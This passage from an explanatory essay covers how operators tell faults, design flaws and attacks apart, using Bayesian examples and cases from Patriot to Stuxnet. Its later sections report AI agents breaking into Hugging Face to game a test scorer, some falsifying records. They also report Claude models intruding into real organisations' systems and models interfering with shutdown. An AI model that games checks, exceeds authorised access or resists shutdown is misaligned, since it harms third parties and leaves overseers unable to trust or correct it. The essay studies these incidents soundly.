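### A detour towards hostile ground

The same reasoning can include all three causes. Suppose an army has records of 10,000 occasions when a supply truck left its route (all numbers here are invented). Faults caused 30 percent of them, the design of the planning software caused 68 percent, and attacks caused 2 percent. An operator who knows only that a truck has left its route should start from these percentages as prior probabilities.

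She then sees the truck heading towards hostile ground while every reading on her screen is normal. This would happen in 5 percent of faults, because a broken part can send the truck in any direction but usually causes an abnormal reading. It would happen in 2 percent of design cases, because the planner normally avoids hostile ground. It would happen in 50 percent of attacks, because an attacker has good reason to steer the truck that way and hide the change.

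Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / P(evidence)

For an attack, this is 0.02 × 0.50 / 0.0386, or about 0.26. Counting cases gives the same answers:

| Cause | Truck leaves its route | It heads for hostile ground with normal readings | An independent position check also disagrees |
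|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 3,000 (30%) | 150 (39%) | 15 (14%) |
| Design | 6,800 (68%) | 136 (35%) | about 1 (1%) |
| Attack | 200 (2%) | 100 (26%) | 90 (85%) |

When the truck heads for hostile ground, an attack becomes thirteen times as likely, but it is still the least likely of the three causes. An operator who acted on the most likely cause would treat the detour as a fault.

She also has to consider what each mistake would cost. Suppose that letting the truck continue costs 20 units if it has a fault, nothing if the detour is part of the design, and 200 if an attacker is steering it. Aborting the trip costs 15 whatever the cause. Before she knows where the truck is heading, the average cost of letting it continue is

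0.30 × 20 + 0.68 × 0 + 0.02 × 200 = 10,

so she should let it go on. Once she sees it heading for hostile ground, the average cost is

0.39 × 20 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.26 × 200 ≈ 60.

She should now abort, although there is about a three in four chance that nobody has attacked the truck. She doesn't need to settle on an explanation first.

Her decision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If they caused one surprise in a thousand on this road instead of one in fifty, the chance that an attack caused the same detour would be below 2 percent. The expected loss from continuing would then be about 14 units, so she should let the truck go on. Operators who don't adjust when they move between quiet roads and front lines will underreact at the front or abort too often on quiet roads.

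Her estimate also depends on what she believes an attacker can do to her screen. If she assumed that an attack would nearly always show up there, she might expect normal readings and a hostile detour in only 2 percent of attacks. She would then put the chance of an attack at about 1 percent and let the truck continue. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would be relying on readings that the attacker controls. One pilot quoted by AFCEA similarly worried that an attack on a monitor such as Sentinel could lead a pilot into a bad decision.

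A position check that doesn't use the suspect signals is much more useful. Suppose a drone overhead or a sealed wheel counter disagrees with the truck's reported position in 10 percent of these faults, 1 percent of the design cases and 90 percent of the attacks. A disagreement then raises the chance of an attack from 26 to 85 percent (last column of the table). This assumes that whoever falsified the satellite position has not also tampered with the check.

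If the check agrees with the reported position, 10 attacks remain among about 280 cases, and the chance of an attack falls below 4 percent. Letting the truck continue would still lead to an average loss of about 17 units, slightly more than aborting, because so many of the remaining cases are faults. Given these losses, the operator should abort whatever the check shows, so she gains nothing by letting the truck drive on while she waits for the result. The result will still help her decide what to do next, such as whether to warn other operators and look for an intruder.

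The check would also be worth waiting for if aborting meant a larger loss, such as 30 units, provided that the answer came before the truck was in danger. She should then abort after a disagreement and continue after an agreement, which would reduce her average loss from 30 units to about 20.

Even after an agreement, a fault and a design choice would be almost equally likely. Engineers could separate them later by running the truck's recorded inputs through a clean copy of its software. If the clean copy produced the same detour, the detour probably came from the design. If it produced the normal route, something in the truck had broken or somebody had altered its software. False satellite signals would complicate this test, because the clean copy would receive the same false position and might make the same turn.

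### The cost of false alarms

In the same example, aborting whenever the truck does something unexpected would be worse than never aborting, even though aborting can be right when an attack is unlikely. Over the 10,000 surprises, losses would total 100,000 units if the operator let every truck continue and 150,000 if she aborted every trip. They would fall to about 83,000 if she aborted only when the truck headed for hostile ground with normal readings.

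That policy would still produce many false alarms. Of its 386 aborted trips, 286 would involve no attacker, and in 136 of those the truck would have nothing wrong with it. Each aborted trip would delay the hospital's supplies. The 15 units include that delay but not the effect of repeated false alarms on the operator.

An operator may start to respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes simulated flights in which a sensor warned pilots of missiles. As false alarms became more common, pilots took longer to react to a warning and more missiles hit their aircraft. Most of the A320 pilots turned down their collision-avoidance system after a few false orders.

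The officers with the ground vehicle handled false alerts well, but they faced only a few, and each mission gave them a chance to look for confirmation. A false warning therefore does less harm if it identifies something the operator can check. If Sentinel reports that the wheel counter and the satellite position disagree, she can check both. A report of only a possible attack would make her search the whole machine, and she may stop bothering after repeated false alarms.

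An adversary can also cause false alarms. If he learns that the operator aborts whenever her truck turns towards hostile ground, he can make her abort just by falsifying the truck's position enough to make it turn that way.

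## Military and industrial cases in which a machine was misread

Unlike researchers running a simulator, who know the cause of every surprise, the operators in the incidents below learned the cause much later or never, and some causes are still disputed.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar and software detect and classify airborne objects, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was deployed to destroy ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

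In the early hours of 23 March, Kuwaiti time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge and got no reply.

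The crew had little other information about nearby aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. They accepted the software's classification and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had applied its criteria as written. Its programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that a fault had stopped the Tornado's IFF from replying, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the Patriot crew had held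 their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American and British officials disagreed about how much weight to give the failed IFF. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's training, rules of engagement and classification criteria. Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

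After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any shot. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed in the second shootdown, on 2 April. The system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

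The officer took the missile for a real threat and wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Near its target, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot. The current American directive addresses this kind of confusion by requiring controls to be easy to understand.

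In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Ricks (2004) reported that the military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Accounts also differ on who decided to fire. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that people had the final say in both shootdowns. In Hawley's account of the second, the person whose order led to the shot did not mean to authorise it.

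### Automation bias

Horowitz and his co-authors attribute both shootdowns partly to automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when there are signs that it is wrong. They report that people are slow to trust a machine but defer to it once they believe it works. In flight simulators, people with very good but imperfect automation overlooked problems it didn't point out (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger (errors of commission). Expertise doesn't prevent either kind of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

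The British inquiry found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Hawley traces this culture to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it became complacent. The Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews, despite anecdotal reports that the automatic mode had nearly caused friendly-fire incidents. Hawley had warned against relying on that mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

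Scharre calls a person who must authorise each attack a natural fail-safe. The Tornado's loss shows how much this safeguard depends on what the person knows. The crew could refuse to fire, but they had no independent view of the aircraft and only a minute to look for one. Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because a more sceptical crew would still have faced a missile symbol and an unanswered challenge, and might have fired anyway.

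Operators who trusted Patriot were also right most of the time. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. But the two shootdowns were 18 percent of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, the same kind of imbalance that makes most alarms false when attacks are rare.

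The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over Patriot. It also wanted the military to repair the encrypted form of IFF, and was puzzled that nobody had done so despite its poor performance in many exercises. The immediate response to the second shootdown was more drastic. Patriot units could fire only with specific authority from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat, though luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

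The Army later taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

In both shootdowns, someone who knew Patriot's software could have predicted what it would do. It classified anything that met its criteria as a missile, and in automatic mode it fired once a launcher was ready. The crews were surprised because nobody had taught them enough about either rule. This supports Roff and Danks's view that soldiers need to know why a weapon acts. It gives less support to the view that the weapon itself must be predictable, because Patriot was already largely predictable.

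Crews can also shoot down their own aircraft without deferring to software in this way. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a Navy investigation into how the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. Investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi forces had launched drones and missiles earlier than expected, which put more strain on the crew. Poor training and unreliable equipment also contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, so an army that eliminated automation bias would still need to fix these problems.

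### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system gave its warning the "highest" level of confidence, according to Horowitz and colleagues. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack.

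Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not yet have detected missiles launched from America.

Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and had put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent. If his account is accurate, he reported the alarm as false when he thought it was about as likely to be real.

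The consequences of each possible mistake help explain Petrov's decision. Wrongly reporting an attack might have helped to start a nuclear war. If he had wrongly reported a malfunction, the radars would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, and the Soviet leadership would have lost that time but could still have responded. As with the truck's detour towards hostile ground, Petrov could choose a response without first settling on an explanation.

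Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. The false alarm came from the system's design, which hadn't allowed for that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, rather than from a broken part. Strictly speaking, Petrov was wrong to call it a malfunction, but the distinction made no difference that night. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log up to date during the alarm.

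Historians still disagree about how close the world came to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and the commanders above him might have waited for radar confirmation too. Most of what people know about his reasoning comes from his own recollections years later, when he already knew he had been right.

Petrov could learn little from the system's stated confidence, because it came from the same satellites that he doubted. His best evidence came from outside the machine, in his expectation that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. The Patriot crew had no such mismatch to notice, since a real attack on a radar looks like a single anti-radiation missile flying at it.

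An operator can't always rely on this kind of reasoning. American planners could have begun with a small attack if they had known that Soviet officers would dismiss it.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Thousands of centrifuges at the Natanz plant in Iran enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In 2009 and early 2010, an unusual number of them failed because Stuxnet, a malicious program, had infected the industrial computers that controlled them.

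Security researchers later worked out two methods of attack from the code. An early version closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. A later version sped them up from their usual 63,000 or so turns a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, then waited nearly a month before slowing them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. Both methods stressed the machines, and the long gaps between attacks made a pattern hard to see.

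The plant's operators saw normal readings throughout. According to a 2013 analysis of the code by the German engineer Ralph Langner, the early version recorded 21 seconds of readings from healthy sensors before an attack. It then played them to the monitoring system in a loop while the pressure rose.

The operators also knew that their centrifuges, which were an old design, were unreliable. The plant normally replaced up to a tenth of its machines each year. When more broke than usual and the screens showed nothing wrong, bad parts and careless work were natural explanations. In 2012 the *New York Times* journalist David Sanger, relying on unnamed officials, reported that the attackers had wanted the Iranians to blame faulty parts, poor engineering or their own incompetence, and that Iran dismissed some of its staff.

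Sanger also reported that the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. This was sensible, because a person watching a centrifuge doesn't depend on the computer that reports its speed. But an observer could not have seen the pressure inside a sealed centrifuge, or easily judged by eye whether it was spinning a third too fast.

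A security company in Belarus discovered the program in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far from Natanz. That November, Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. An American research institute estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges during the period of the attack. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially accepted responsibility, although Sanger's sources said the two countries had built the program together. Analysts disagree about how much the program delayed Iran's enrichment, which continued to expand.

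The staff at Natanz doubted their centrifuges and their colleagues when they should have doubted their screens, which they trusted at first. The attackers needed both the doubt and the trust. Several hundred centrifuges failed there in a normal year, so the attackers could hide a good deal of damage in the usual total. If only ten had normally failed, the loss of hundreds would have pointed to something other than wear. This is some of the best support for making machines predictable, since an attacker can more easily disguise sabotage in a machine that often fails by itself.

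### The drone that landed in Iran

On 4 December 2011, Iranian media reported that Iranian forces had brought down an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone. A few days later, state television showed an aircraft that looked almost undamaged. The NATO force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan the week before.

The operators presumably knew that their radio link had failed and that the drone hadn't come home. Neither fact clearly established the cause. Links fail for many innocent reasons, and engineers usually program such drones to circle or return to base when they lose contact. American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction.

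Iran gave a different account. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that month that specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it to rely on its autopilot. He said they then sent it false satellite signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its home base. He attributed the damage to its underside to a small difference in altitude between the two sites.

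No public inquiry has settled the matter. In June 2012, a University of Texas team showed that the general method could work by using false signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. But that drone used civilian satellite signals, and military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to fake. It isn't publicly known what the RQ-170 would have done if someone had jammed the encrypted signals. The aircraft might also have survived fairly intact if it had lost its link and glided down by itself.

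Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. A malfunction was less embarrassing for the United States than a hijacking, and Iran gained prestige by claiming to have hijacked the drone. The best evidence would be the drone's internal logs, which Iran had, and the American record of its last transmissions.

If the Iranian account is true, the drone's captors exploited its predictability, which would make this a case of behavioural hacking. They could count on it to switch to autopilot when it lost its link and then land where it calculated its base to be. Random behaviour after a lost link would hardly have been better, because the operators would have lost far more drones to ordinary radio failures. Designers could instead use the drone's motion sensors as an independent position check, like the truck's wheel counter.

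### A suspected attack over Bulgaria

Interference with satellite navigation has become a routine hazard for civilian aircraft and ships. In June 2025, the airline association IATA reported that the number of times aircraft lost satellite signals had risen by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. Crews usually notice jamming, which drowns out the real signal, but spoofing may give no warning.

Crews can now expect interference on some routes, which creates the opposite risk to the one at Natanz. On 31 August 2025, the pilots of an aircraft carrying European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen reported trouble with satellite navigation as they neared Plovdiv, Bulgaria. Air traffic controllers offered them an approach that used ground-based equipment, and they landed safely.

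The next day, the Commission announced that the aircraft had experienced jamming and that Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. Early press reports said the plane had circled for an hour. But the tracking service Flightradar24 found that the flight had taken only nine minutes longer than scheduled, and that the aircraft had reported good satellite signals from take-off to landing. Within days, Bulgaria's prime minister told parliament that records showed no prolonged jamming, only the kind of partial signal loss common in densely populated areas.

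The pilots didn't need to know whether they faced an attack, a weak signal or a broken receiver, because ground-based guidance was the right choice in each case. The cause mattered much more to the officials, because a government that blames a foreign power for a weak signal may respond to an attack that never took place.

### Comparing the mistakes

| Case | What people concluded | What later evidence indicated |
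|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An enemy missile was attacking | A friendly aircraft with a failed IFF met overly broad criteria |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile might be coming | Radar interference had created a false track |
| Petrov, 1983 | The warning was false | Sunlight on clouds had caused it |
| Natanz, 2009–10 | Machines or staff were at fault | An attacker had sabotaged the centrifuges |
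| RQ-170, 2011 | The drone had malfunctioned | Still disputed |

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong, while Petrov rightly doubted one. Staff at Natanz mistook an attack for a fault, and the RQ-170's operators may have done the same. More scepticism would have helped the Patriot crews, but a crew too ready to dismiss its screen could have let through one of the nine real missiles. The staff at Natanz needed to know which part of the system to doubt. An outside check would have helped in every case, such as a fuller picture of the air traffic or a speed gauge that the infected computers couldn't reach.

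These cases can't show how often operators make each mistake, because their fame has little to do with how typical they are. Two Patriot shootdowns killed allied airmen and led to official inquiries, while few people remember the nine engagements in which the crews were right to trust the system. Petrov's story became known only after the Soviet Union fell. An officer who doubted a true warning in some lesser crisis may have had good reason to keep quiet.

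Successful deceptions are the least likely to become known. If Stuxnet hadn't spread beyond Natanz, the plant's operators might still blame poor parts for the broken centrifuges. Other plants and armies may also have recorded sabotage as wear and tear.

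## Unexpected actions by AI agents in 2026 and how they were explained

In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew they had been attacked, unlike the staff at Natanz, who had mistaken an attack for wear and tear. But they did not know who or what had attacked them, and the explanation for the attack changed several times over the next six weeks.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own agents

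Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that a system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company didn't know which model drove the agents, but supposed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model that had none. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On this account, someone had chosen a target and directed the agents to attack it.

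According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company first responded as a worried customer, contacting Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

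On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies needed each other's evidence because Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not where it came from, and OpenAI could not tell how far its misbehaving agents had gone.

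OpenAI could have investigated more thoroughly before then. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes on an internal server, at first to ask for a file that they needed for a task but couldn't access. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging such notes, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. Responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

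The responders in June correctly identified the test that was causing the trouble. They apparently didn't investigate why agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were working together, or whether agents in the next run would do the same. Closing a particular gap can fix a fault, but the agents were still inclined to look for gaps when the tests resumed.

Hugging Face had to treat the intrusion as an attack and lock the intruder out, whoever was behind it. OpenAI's own models had carried out the intrusion, so OpenAI had to stop the tests, withdraw the main model and examine how it had trained that model.

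### What the agents were after

Asking what the agents wanted means taking Dennett's intentional stance towards them. Investigators had plenty of material for this because the agents write out their reasoning as they work.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both first concluded that the agents broke in to get test solutions. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

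*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI, reached a somewhat different view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures how long a task AI models can handle, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To them, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that would score their work, rather than to steal answers.

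The best evidence for this is that, within hours of their first messages, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. Another copy of the answers would not have helped them pass this check, but knowing how the scorer worked might have.

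As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were wrong to believe that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records, and they could have got full marks by submitting what they had. They broke into another company's systems largely in the hope of getting round this supposed check. An operator who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop. To predict the intrusion, she would also have needed to know about their mistaken belief.

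The statistical evidence is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had AI programs read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive the agents expressed. The programs found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the records and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. At least 86 agents must have expressed both, so these labels do little to show which explanation is right. Asked to pick each agent's main motive, the programs chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. If 15 of those 60 belonged in the other group, the two motives would be about equally common. Wijk and colleagues say the motives were often hard to tell apart and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

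Wijk and colleagues give other reasons for caution. The programs that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They couldn't question the other model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

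The argument based on the answers the agents already had rests on their actions as well as on written reasoning, because they kept looking after they had correct answers.

The records are strong evidence against the innocent explanation that the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the test. In the sample that investigators examined for this question, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that the intrusion was a legitimate part of the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

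### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI's technical report gives three reasons why the agents went so far to satisfy the scorer: impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned work. The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't explain why they went that far.

The first is a set-up error. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. If that estimate is right, models must have reached some of their "correct" answers by unintended means.

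Persistence made things worse, because the longer OpenAI let its agents work, the more likely they were to end up in the exchange of messages. An agent that gave up on an impossible task after an hour would have done badly on the test but harmed nobody.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made the model more likely to do such things again. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing beyond the intended tools increased during one of the main model's training runs. Another part of training taught models to work together through an official channel, and OpenAI thinks they came to do the same through channels they had improvised.

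To test how much the instructions mattered, OpenAI then gave models the instructions and software it uses in its public products. Their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. However, the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and on 11 July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

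It is harder to say whether the agents had goals of their own. Nothing in either report suggests that they wanted anything from Hugging Face beyond help with the test. But some of them gave up their own chance of passing to find out something useful to the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. They may have learned this from training in teamwork. If so, helping the others was both their own goal and a product of how OpenAI had built them.

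The intrusion was therefore a design problem that the impossible tasks triggered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which attributes the intrusion partly to the models as well as to their surroundings.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed its account of the training, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues was not meant to cover that question. METR wants future inquiries to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

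### Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access and had to find a hidden piece of information. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the tests. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. When the models came across real companies, they treated them as part of the exercise.

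If the false belief were the whole explanation, a model should stop once it learned the truth. The three models reacted differently:

- An internal research model realised that its target had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet and wrote that its plan would then be "NOT okay". It talked itself out of this, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the scene. It never reconsidered, and when strangers' computers responded to what it had done, it took them for scripted characters.
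- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on.

The false belief explains the first model's behaviour well. It also explains much of what Mythos 5 did, although Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. It explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. Anthropic says that models that kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two need another explanation, perhaps that training had made the model too intent on finishing its task.

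Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (giving a model the right aims). The company was judging its own products, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published this account. But the evidence for a set-up error is stronger than in OpenAI's case. The Claude models had been told that everything in reach was simulated, and they used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's agents forced their way out and often acknowledged that they were exceeding their task.

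The victims had even less chance than Hugging Face of working out the cause. The earliest incident took place in April, but nobody investigated until Anthropic began its review on 23 July, at least twelve weeks later. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion. An engineer who spotted a strange login in May would have had far more reason to suspect a criminal than an AI company's safety test.

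### A model that did not reliably stay within its scope

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

A company can withhold a model without knowing why it misbehaves, just as the truck's operator can abort a trip before she knows the cause of a detour. Deciding when to release the model is harder. "Not reliably" could mean that the model misbehaves occasionally for no discernible reason, or that it misbehaves almost every time a task is impossible and hardly ever otherwise. The second problem would be easier to fix, but testers could miss it altogether if all their tasks had solutions.

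### Resisting shutdown or misreading an instruction

Researchers had already disagreed about a simpler case of apparent disobedience. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to preserve themselves.

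In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, re-examined the experiment. They read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that also interfered with the shutdown, and found that the model treated the problems as its main assignment and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if some problems remained unsolved, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini.

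The change in wording helps distinguish the two explanations because they predict different results. A model that was confused about which instruction mattered more should comply once somebody tells it which one does, whereas a model that wanted to keep running should go on resisting, because the clarification doesn't remove its reason to resist. However, the experiment can't rule out a weak wish to keep running that a firm instruction overrides.

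Confusion also doesn't explain every case. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested many more versions of the instructions. Several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97 percent. Results depended heavily on wording. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, even though one would expect it to carry more weight there.

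Clearer instructions might have prevented most of Anthropic's incidents, since its models lacked information about which systems were off limits. Such instructions would probably have helped less at OpenAI, where agents had been told which method to use and described their own actions as out of scope. But the hundredfold drop under OpenAI's product instructions suggests that a reminder can make a model follow a rule far more often, even if the model already had the rule.

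### Erratic errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to measure how far a model's failures resemble confusion and how far they resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong aim. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into a part that repeats and a part that varies. If *x* is the result of one attempt, *t* is the right result and E is the average over attempts, then

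E[(*x* − *t*)²] = (E[*x*] − *t*)² + E[(*x* − E[*x*])²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average attempt is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error "incoherence":

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose three trucks each try four times to stop at a marked line. Positive numbers are metres past the line and negative numbers are metres short of it.

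| Truck | Four stops | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
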